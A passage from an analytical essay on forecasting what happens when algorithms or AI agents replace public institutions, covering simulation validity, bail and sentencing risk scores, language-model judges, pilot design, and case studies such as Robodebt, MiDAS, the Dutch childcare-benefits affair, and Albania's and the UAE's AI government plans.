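Researchers can check a simulation of how people respond to a survey message by running the experiment on people. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that nobody can check a prediction this way if the event never happens. No modern city has abolished its police and courts for ten years and kept good records, so there are no data for testing a simulation of that. Luo and colleagues want someone other than the body that commissions a simulation to validate it, which is sensible because a council could use one to justify a closure it has already planned.

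The models' training data is a further problem, because nearly all of it was written by people who lived under some kind of institution. A simulated shopkeeper may keep his promises because the shopkeepers in the training data did, and many of those could have been taken to court for breaking them. This is the Lucas critique again, with behaviour learned under the old rules carried over to the new ones. Simulations could also err in the opposite direction and show too much disorder, because much of what people have written about the end of government is fiction about looting and warlords, which a model might reproduce.

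A researcher could test a simulator on removals that have already happened, such as the police strike in Ceará or the closure of American benefit offices, but a model may have read about them. In the test by Shao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the published experiments in 20 out of 20 attempts, although it didn't reproduce the key figure. It would be better to use events from after a model's training, starting with small cuts and moving on to whole closures to see how quickly the accuracy falls. Running every test with several models would also help. If their results differ on the direction of the effect, as they did for the double auction, the simulation can't support a forecast without other evidence.

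Until someone has done this, simulations are more useful for finding possible outcomes than for estimating how likely they are. If simulated tenants respond to the office's closure by moving in together, the council can ask real tenants whether they would do the same. But if this happens in half the runs, the council shouldn't conclude that it has a 50% chance of happening in reality.

### Simulating institutions staffed by AI agents

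Simulations give better evidence when the system being forecast will also consist of AI agents. If the town keeps its housing-benefit office but replaces the caseworkers with six AI agents, the council can simulate the office with the same model, prompts and software it plans to use. It doesn't have to assume that a language model behaves like a person, because the staff will be language models.

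Some of the findings above apply directly to such an office. Rehm's agents approved a harmful rule far more often when its preview didn't show the harm. That is a practical warning for anyone who lets AI agents approve each other's rules, though it is a poor guide to how human councillors vote. Chupilkin's results would matter to a firm choosing a marketplace for its trading agents. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not as imitations of human ones. They also think nobody has yet built one with enough scale, independence and complexity to count as a society, a standard that towns of ten agents don't meet.

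The simulation still differs from the office. Suppliers replace their models every few months, and in Chupilkin's market changing the model could matter as much as changing the rules. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent makes a disastrous decision on one claim in 10,000, a test on 1,000 claims has about a 90% chance of missing it. A computer can easily run 100,000 claims instead, but only if somebody can write that many realistic ones.

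The claimants are the hardest part to simulate because they will still be people. They may misunderstand the agents, give up, or learn which words get a claim approved. Simulated claimants have all the weaknesses of other simulated people, so predicting how claimants will behave is no easier than before. The council can learn how real claimants respond by letting the agents handle some real claims and comparing the results with those of its human caseworkers.

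## Trials that compare human and automated decisions

Comparing software with human caseworkers on real cases is difficult because a human decision can prevent researchers from getting the evidence needed to judge it. Bail is the best-studied example. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or keep him in jail, based largely on whether she expects him to return to court and stay out of trouble. If she jails him, researchers can't observe whether he would have done so.

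### Calculating what a bail algorithm could achieve

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past bail cases from New York City and calculated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. The algorithm learned to estimate risk using data on the defendants whom judges had released. In the main results, "crime" means failing to appear in court.

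An algorithm can look better than it is if researchers fill in the missing outcomes in the simplest way, by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. A judge may have jailed someone because he threatened a witness during the hearing, which the court's data don't show. If the algorithm released him because of his record, researchers would count a success that would probably not have happened.

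Kleinberg and colleagues avoided having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date, and the strict one releases 80, of whom 15 do. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and have the algorithm jail the ten it rates as riskiest. If seven of those ten missed court, 80 people remain free and 11 of them fail to appear, four fewer than under the strict judge.

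This method only tests whom to jail in addition to those the lenient judge jailed. Estimating the effect for the whole city also requires an assumption about people whom the judges jailed and the algorithm would release. The best-known estimates are that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or that jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The need for this assumption is one reason to treat both figures as upper limits.

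Judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two, preventing violent crime and avoiding racial inequity. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. The researchers could not rule out every other aim.

### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose along with releases. These results fall far short of the calculated gains and look much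 like what would have happened if judges had released a few more people without any score.

Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional differences in trends. But judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, and Albright (2023) found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. An algorithm can therefore contribute to a disparity between two people even when it gives them the same score.

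The most detailed evidence comes from Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical but received different recommendations. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, although judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

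Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect with difference-in-differences, using offenders who weren't eligible for a score as the comparison group. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although locking up riskier people in place of safer ones should have reduced it. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

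Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so youth counts heavily in almost every risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may understand the risk, but a researcher who assumes that she only wanted to prevent crime will record a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason.

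Under Virginia's guidelines, the score for sex offenders could only lengthen sentences, and people just above the cutoff did get sentences 34% longer than those just below. But sentences for sex offenders as a whole became shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if an offender they had treated leniently committed another crime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews at four large American criminal courts, reports that judges there selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions.

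### Advice compared with replacement

Kleinberg and colleagues calculated the effect of letting an algorithm decide, but Kentucky and Virginia only used algorithms to advise the people deciding. The disappointing results in those states therefore show that the calculation poorly predicted the effects of the policy they adopted, but don't refute the calculation itself.

A state that made the score binding might get closer to the calculated gains. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. The comparison held the share of defendants released constant, so judges weren't rated worse merely for preferring to release more people. But a judge who released a risky teenager ahead of a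 safer 40-year-old out of mercy would still be rated worse.

Whether automation would be an improvement depends on what the public wants from bail and sentencing. Most overrides look like mistakes if the only aim is to prevent crime and missed court dates, but if people also want courts to be lenient with the young, full automation would remove that leniency. Under Virginia's advisory scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the relative length of their sentences rose by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that full compliance with the scores would have produced increases of 15 points and 53%. A legislature could remove age from the formula, but it would lose one of the best predictors and part of the expected benefit.

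The benefit of predicting reoffending may be modest. The best model that Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. It could sort many people by risk, but it isn't clear how much it added to what judges already knew.

### AI models on judges' cases

Unlike a bail algorithm, which makes one kind of prediction, a language model can read a whole case file and write a ruling. Researchers have therefore begun giving language models the same cases as human judges.

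In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had heard a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The human judges had responded somewhat to sympathy, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a 2026 lecture by Posner.

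In a later study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran asked which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. A Czech report on the study, Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, gives the share of rulings that were legally correct.

| Who decided | Legally correct rulings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
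| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Posner and Saran regard it as a strength that judges may depart from the textbook answer to avoid a bad result where the law sets a flexible standard, and they don't conclude that the judges were careless. That is a fair point about judging in general, but it fits this experiment less well. The judges did not favour the more sympathetic side, which removes the most obvious good reason for bending a rule, and Posner said in his lecture that some of them made factual or legal errors. The score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the other 48% was good judgment rather than error.

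Many legal questions, such as whether somebody behaved "reasonably", have no textbook answer. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 such judgements and found that the models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less. The models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and corporations more than the participants did, which matters a good deal if the government chooses the model that acts as judge.

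### What agreement with a human ruling leaves out

Studies often score an AI judge by how often it agrees with a human one. Because human judges often disagree with each other, a model that matched one of them perfectly would only be copying that judge's habits. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under.

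The 55% comes from matched cases that were probably not typical of the whole. Magistrates refused release on a personal bond (without cash bail) in 82.5% of all the cases, and two people who refused at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Whether or not the matched cases were typical, 70% agreement between a model and a judge means little unless the study also reports how often a second judge would have agreed with the first.

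Manchanda and colleagues found that simple formulas could reproduce most of the magistrates' decisions, but no good formula explained the remaining 2% to 33%, depending on the magistrate. They checked a sample of these unexplained decisions by hand, and each was explained by a clerical error, a charge from outside the county, or something the magistrate had mentioned that the database left out. Software that read only the database would have missed the same facts.

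Agreement on the result is also weak evidence of good reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had people grade models' analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 analyses, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the model predicted the court's decision. The study also tested other models as graders, and they agreed with each other but not with the human graders. Replacing the human graders with models would therefore have hidden the problem.

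A ruling's reasons matter because the losing side may need grounds for an appeal and later courts may follow the ruling. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal chamber. The models averaged 72% on factual correctness but less than 40% on legal reasoning, and examiners warned that one model's ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." Models have improved since then, but a polished ruling is still weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Posner added in his lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, which he thinks is partly true of human judges too.

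Private arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let someone other than a court settle it, is a likely place for AI to start deciding real cases. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes that need no hearing. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes how the system summarises both sides' documents, lets the parties correct the summary and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator can revise before making it final. Early tests suggested cost savings of 35% to 45%, but the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026). Because a human reviews each draft, this is a trial of assistance more than of replacement. That review could also become a formality. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration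 Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI.

### When people learn the rule

Researchers later ran the algorithm on the New York defendants' records, so the defendants could not have changed their behavior in response to it. Once a system is making decisions, people have a reason to find out what it rewards. Computer scientists use the term performative prediction when a deployed model changes the data on which it is judged. D(θ) denotes the cases that arise while rule θ is in force. Developers usually test a new rule θ on D(θ₀), the cases that arose under the old rule θ₀, but once deployed, the rule will be applied to D(θ).

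Suppose that 60 of every 100 defendants bring a letter from a landlord confirming their address. Of these, 10% miss their court date, compared with 40% of the 40 people without a letter. A court programs its software to release any group whose rate of missed dates is below 15%, so it releases everyone with a letter. Word gets round, and 20 of the 40 others persuade a friend to write one. There are now 80 people with letters, and the number who miss court is

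60 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.40 = 14

which is 17.5% of them instead of 10%. Nobody's honesty about attending court has changed, but the letter has become a worse sign of it.

Updating the software with the new data creates a cycle. Since 17.5% is over the limit, the court stops accepting letters, and people stop asking friends to write false ones. The rate among those with letters falls back to 10%, so the court accepts letters again after the next update, and people go back to asking for false ones. Economists call this kind of problem the Lucas critique. A model can also change behaviour for the better. If the 20 people responded by finding stable homes, and this made them as reliable as the original 60, the rate would stay at 10% and the court could release more people safely.

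People can exploit the way an AI judge responds to arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has some models argue a case as advocates while 20 model set-ups judge it from identical prompts. Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports that researchers at two Irish universities found that the quality of the arguments could influence every major model they tested. Good advocates influence human judges too, and often they should, but a lawyer can't rehearse in front of the judge who will hear her case. If she has access to the same model as the court, she can try a thousand versions of her argument on it and file the one that wins most often. A trial of an AI judge will make it look more reliable than it will be later if nobody yet has a reason to do this.

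### Why a small trial may not predict full replacement

Organisations that volunteer for a trial tend to be unusual. The economist Hunt Allcott showed this in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), using 111 randomised trials of letters that compared American households' energy use with their neighbours'. The first ten trials substantially overstated the savings at the 101 later sites, even though each could be accurate about its own site. One reason was that energy companies in more environmentally minded areas joined earlier, and their customers responded more to the letters. Similarly, a court that volunteers to try an AI system is more likely to have tidy records and a judge who wants the system to work.

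A programme's results can depend as much on who runs it as on where it runs. Kenya's government planned to hire thousands of extra primary school teachers on fixed-term contracts, a policy that had worked in an earlier trial. In *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly divided schools into three groups. An international charity hired the extra teachers for one group, the government hired them on identical contracts for another, and the remaining schools got none. Pupils' test scores rose significantly where the charity hired the teachers, but didn't rise where the government hired them.

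Differences between the teachers explained little of this gap. Bold and colleagues point instead to political opposition, which delayed the government's programme and changed how people understood the contracts. For example, teachers who expect their union to win them permanent jobs have less reason to worry about contract renewal. The study is unusually persuasive because two different managers ran the same policy in the same country at the same time. The parallel for software is a pilot that the supplier's best engineers look after, followed by a national system that may use identical code but that a ministry's overstretched IT department has to maintain.

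A trial may also succeed because people are still there to catch the software's errors. Suppose the town's housing-benefit office receives 2,000 claims a month, the software gets 5% of decisions wrong, everyone with a wrong decision appeals, and the appeals staff can correct 20 decisions a month.

| | Claims decided by software | Wrong decisions | Corrected on appeal | Left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
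| Trial | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Full adoption | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Full adoption, half the appeals staff | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The trial looks perfect, and the software never gets worse. Halving the appeals staff does little further harm because they were already overwhelmed. A council that measured only its trial's final outcomes would have no warning of this problem, but could have detected it by counting how many decisions the staff had to correct.

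Other effects appear only when one system decides every case. The magistrates in Harris County made different mistakes, so each magistrate's mistakes affected only the defendants assigned to them. With a single model, a defendant's outcome would no longer depend on which magistrate they happened to get, which would be fairer. But if the model favoured the government, as the models in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* tended to, it would do so in every courtroom, and there would be no judges with different views whose decisions could reveal the pattern.

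Small trials can also underestimate the benefits of full automation. During a trial, staff are still learning the software, and the organisation is paying for both the old and new systems and has not yet saved money by closing offices. Forecasters should therefore scrutinise disappointing trials as closely as successful ones, and ask which features of the trial would disappear under full adoption.

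### What a reversible pilot is worth

An imperfect trial can still be very valuable if it prevents a bad decision. Suppose that replacing an institution has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a harm of 200. A trial costs 10, can be undone afterwards, and gives the correct result 80% of the time, whether the replacement would be beneficial or harmful. The government adopts the replacement only if the trial succeeds.

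| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the institution | – | 0 |
| Adopt outright | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 | −20 |
| Pilot first | 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 200 − 10 | +22 |

The plan is worth trying only with the pilot. The pilot would lead the government to reject some good replacements, which reduces the expected gain by 12, but it would also cut the expected loss from bad ones from 80 to 16. The government could pay up to 32 for the pilot before leaving things alone became the better choice. If the pilot costs 10, its results must be correct at least 64% of the time for the plan to be worth trying.

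This assumes the pilot is equally good at recognising success and failure, but flaws in small trials mostly make bad replacements look good. If half of the bad replacements pass because the sites volunteered and people were on hand to catch errors, the plan is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −2. The government would then do slightly better to keep the institution than to run the pilot and act on its result. It could improve the pilot by choosing sites at random, having ordinary staff run it, and continuing long enough for people to learn to game the system.

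The pilot also has to be reversible in practice. If the town dismisses its caseworkers when the pilot starts and can't replace them, a bad result comes too late to help, and the plan is worth −30, which is the −20 from adopting outright minus 10 for the pilot. To be able to go back, the town needs to keep some trained staff, records that people can still use, and a contract the council can leave. Even then, going back may not restore everything, as happened with Medicaid enrolment in Indiana after the state gave up IBM's system.

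Sometimes it is better to spend money on making full adoption reversible than on a pilot. If the government were sure to notice a failure within a year and could undo it at a total loss of 50 instead of 200, adopting outright would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = +40, more than the pilot's 22. The government would also learn how the replacement works at full scale. But a loss of 50 is plausible only when the harm builds up slowly and somebody is watching closely. A benefits office can repay a claimant it wrongly refused, but he may already have been evicted, and a court can't undo a year someone has spent in jail.

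## What happened when public bodies automated decisions

Most public bodies have switched automated systems on everywhere at once instead of first testing them in a trial they could reverse, so the evidence comes from the audits, court cases and inquiries that followed. These are weaker evidence than a good trial because they have no comparison group, but they cover real claimants at full scale, often for several years. They also tend to preserve the original forecast of savings, because a ministry has to give one when it asks for money.

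### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. When those figures seemed to conflict with the income a person had reported, an officer used to look into the case and could ask the employer for pay records. In 2015 the government decided to automate most of this work and to look for overpayments as far back as 2010. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used software that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, compared the average with what they had reported, and asked them to explain any gap. If they couldn't, the scheme used the average to calculate a debt.

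Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while claiming. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (a simplified rule), the software concludes that she was overpaid by

0.5 × (1,000 − 150) × 13 fortnights = A$5,525

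Averaging especially exposed students to false debts because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an article in The Conversation by someone who wrote an expert report on averaging.

Under Robodebt, officers no longer checked the facts before a demand went out. People had to disprove the debt themselves, with less access to case officers, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*. The scheme affected more than 430,000 people.

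The financial forecast was badly wrong. The savings and running costs below come from the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, as reported by the news agency AAP. The repayment figures come from The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings planned | 4,700 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of the scheme | 971 |
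| Debts refunded or cancelled | 1,760 |
| Compensation agreed in two settlements | 587 |

The scheme therefore cost A$565 million more than it saved, before any compensation. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives a smaller target, A$1.5 billion over five years, for the package that first included the scheme. The larger figure probably covers later expansions too. By either target, the government received less than a third of what it had expected.

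The software calculated correctly, but the rule officials had chosen was wrong because the law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. A clerk applying the same rule by hand would have produced the same false debt, but couldn't have produced hundreds of thousands of them and might have asked to see a payslip first.

The error was not hard to find. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases. The government didn't appeal, so each ruling helped only one person, and the method stayed in place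 until a Federal Court case ended it. The royal commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's weak legal basis. Better forecasting would not have been enough, because some of the people in charge had reasons to ignore it.

### MiDAS

State auditors estimated that mistakes and fraud in Michigan's unemployment benefits had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). In October 2013 the state launched MiDAS, a system that it expected to catch what staff had missed, using fewer staff.

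MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. If the two conflicted, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often to an account she had stopped checking once she found work. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could rule that she had committed fraud, without anyone reading the file. State law then allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a disputed $1,000 overpayment became a bill for $5,000 plus interest.

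By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A person had taken some part in the remaining cases. The state reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed in 2017 up to early May, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was therefore about half as high when a person was involved, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Human involvement was still a weak safeguard, since nearly half of those decisions were wrong.

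The harm came partly from the harsh penalty, which the legislature had set and which would have hurt wrongly accused people under any system. It also came from the program's design. Fraud requires intent, and the designers had let the program infer intent when a claimant did not respond. The software was therefore a larger cause of the harm in Michigan than in Australia, though people chose how it worked. Claimants' lawyers exposed the problem through a federal lawsuit in 2015, and state auditors published critical findings the next year.

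MiDAS later had the opposite problem. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), during the pandemic the system could not classify certain claims as fraudulent, even when the claimant had submitted false documents, because nobody had programmed it to. An official who encountered an unfamiliar kind of fraud could have asked a supervisor what to do.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

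The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked their entitlement afterwards. After a fraud scandal in 2013, ministers wanted tougher enforcement and expected the recovered money to cover its cost. The authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those that scored highest. Formally, this removed no human step, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials weren't told why a file had scored high, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

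One of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. That part of the harm came from the software and the people who designed it.

Much of the financial ruin came from the law and how officials and judges read it. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to return the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. The authority also treated many parents as deliberate fraudsters and refused them repayment plans. Without the model, officials would have examined different parents, probably fewer of them foreign, but would still have ruined those whose paperwork they found incomplete.

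The affair came to light through a lawyer for parents at one childminding agency, a critical 2017 report by the National Ombudsman, and persistent work by journalists and two members of parliament. The cabinet resigned the month after a parliamentary inquiry published its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The state offered tens of thousands of victims at least €30,000 each, and the policy, which was meant to recover money, cost far more than it could have brought in.

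### Routine decisions in Sweden

Automating decisions at scale can work, as it has in Sweden. In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined systems that decide parental benefit, income tax for individuals and permits to learn to drive. It concluded that automation had largely made decisions cheaper, faster and more consistent, as the government had hoped. Officials no longer read each ordinary application, but caseworkers still handled unusual cases.

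The audit also criticized the agencies for doing too little to check the decisions most open to error and cheating. For example, applicants for a driving licence must declare any relevant illness, and a system that doesn't check the declaration will approve someone who hides an illness as quickly as someone who is healthy.

Several things probably made these decisions easier to automate than those in Michigan. Employers and banks already report most of what the tax agency needs, in the form the rules require. A typical applicant also wants the outcome the software gives her, unlike a claimant accused of fraud. Missing information could send a Swedish case to a person, whereas in Michigan it could lead to a finding of fraud. Some of these differences are in the system's design and others are in the kind of decision, and one favourable audit can't show how much each mattered.

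### A forecast of paperwork in New Zealand

Since March 2026, New Zealand's benefits ministry, the MSD, has required about 330,000 people a year to confirm their circumstances or have their payments suspended. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) says the ministry expected a third of those who replied to report a change, but about 80% did. If everyone replied, 264,000 files a year would need a change processed, instead of 110,000. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that only about 46% of the reviews arrived online, so staff had far more handling to do than planned.

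A backlog grew, and some people who had answered on time lost money because nobody had processed their replies. The suspensions affected 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary payments, with some overlap. Separately, 16,270 pensioners and veterans lost a winter heating payment because officials had forgotten to exempt it when drafting the law. The system did what the law required in that case, so the software was not at fault.

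An employee asked about the heating payment on 30 April, two days after it began. For three months, staff kept hearing that the system was working as intended. The review called this "technically correct", according to the Otago Daily Times article *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. Senior leaders learned of the problem on 13 August. The ministry has since repaid everyone, and the sums were small compared with Robodebt's. It corrected the mistake in months instead of years, which may matter more to claimants than whether the ministry had foreseen it.

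### Albania's AI minister

Some much bolder forecasts are still unresolved. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his promise that the country's tenders would be "100% free of corruption". But *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (El País, 2026) reports that he also said he wasn't delegating final decisions to Diella. If so, people will still decide who wins tenders, and the software will at most advise them.

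A year later Diella wasn't doing even that. El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reported in September 2026 that the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, and that officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications. Meanwhile prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built Diella on suspicion of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The agency's director was under house arrest, though no court had convicted anyone. There was no sign that anyone had misused Diella, and the tenders under suspicion didn't include its development, according to *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

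The system hasn't started the job, so the investigation doesn't refute the forecast, but it does raise doubts about whether the system has been given the right job. Prosecutors suspect that the group arranged the abduction of a businessman, who says his captors threatened to kill him unless he withdrew complaints about more than a dozen tenders. Software that scores bids fairly can't score the bid of someone who has been frightened away, or detect that an official wrote the requirements to suit a friend.

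The "100%" claim is also impossible to verify, because successful corruption stays hidden, and a fall in prosecutions could mean that nobody investigated. A better measure would be how many firms bid for each contract and how often there is only one bidder. Albania could give Diella a random half of its tenders and compare the bidding and prices with the other half. More bidders and lower prices for the same work in Diella's half would be good evidence of success. No difference after a few hundred tenders would suggest that the corruption lies elsewhere in the process.

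### Half of government services in the UAE

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates said it would move half of its government services and operations to AI agents within two years. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*, officials had mapped all services and found that AI could be used to some extent in about 70% of them. They ruled out the other 30% because a mistake would be too serious. Every federal AI agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions. The UAE appears to have prepared more than Australia or Michigan did, and the logs could help it find a repeated error early.

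The first federal agents work in procurement, tax auditing, customer satisfaction and technical support. The most impressive figures come from individual emirates, which run their own services. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) says Abu Dhabi's main service platform handles 95% of requests "using AI", and that Dubai's electricity and water authority converted 16 of its 21 services in under 90 days. WAM is the state news agency, and neither figure measures progress towards the federal target. Thirteen of the 16 converted services also depend on one shared framework for reconciling payments, so a single piece of software may account for most of the conversions.

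The target has become easier to meet. In April the prime minister spoke of AI carrying out sequences of actions without human intervention. Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* later described models "supported by" agentic AI, wording the government could satisfy by giving every official an AI assistant. A stricter measure would be the share of all federal cases, counted by volume, that agents complete without staff, published with the rate at which people successfully challenge the results. If that share is near half in April 2028 and the error rate is no higher than before, the forecast will have been right. As of late November the government was still signing up partners and training staff, so nobody can yet say whether it is on course.

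### Public service jobs in New Zealand

New Zealand's forecast appears easier to check. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced a target of no more than 55,000 core public servants by July 2029, about 8,700 fewer than in December 2025, and savings of NZ$2.4 billion (Moir, *$2.4b savings in public service job cull, says govt*). The government expected greater use of AI and digital tools to take over some of the work.

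She called 55,000, or about 1% of the population, the historic norm. *The push for a smaller public service* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2026) disputes this. It puts the share at about 2.7% in 1985 and just under 1% in 1995, so the norm depends on the year one picks.

Officials had warned that the 55,000 figure could increase the risk of poor performance and suggested allowing two more years. The head of the public service disagreed and was open to an even lower number. IT Brief New Zealand's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) draws on 16 released documents and notes that they contain little detailed modelling of savings or of what the extra AI would cost. Back-office staff were to bear most of the cuts, but the officials pointed out that many of them support front-line services indirectly. This is a latent function like the one the Indiana caseworkers had, but here officials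 documented it before the cuts.

The core workforce was 63,912 at the end of June, so the cut had hardly begun. *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the government would have to remove more than 11,000 existing roles, because the budget also creates about 2,400 new ones. It also reports a warning in cabinet papers that a tight cap might push agencies to hire contractors instead. The final count in the 7 November election left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority, and it stayed on as a caretaker that can't take significant decisions (*Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election*, 2026). Willis also lost her seat, and the target may never be properly tested.

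If the headcount target of 55,000 for 2029 survives, meeting it would show only that the government had cut jobs. Showing that AI had taken over the work would also require evidence that the public service was handling as many cases as before, as quickly and accurately, without paying contractors to do the work of former employees. Longer waits for decisions or a jump in successful appeals would count against the forecast, even if the government met the target on time.

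### Announcements mistaken for replacement

Albania, the UAE and New Zealand do not yet provide evidence, good or bad, about what happens when AI replaces the officials in an institution. So far, Albania has an avatar and a specification, the UAE has some working AI agents and a target, and New Zealand has a cap on staff.

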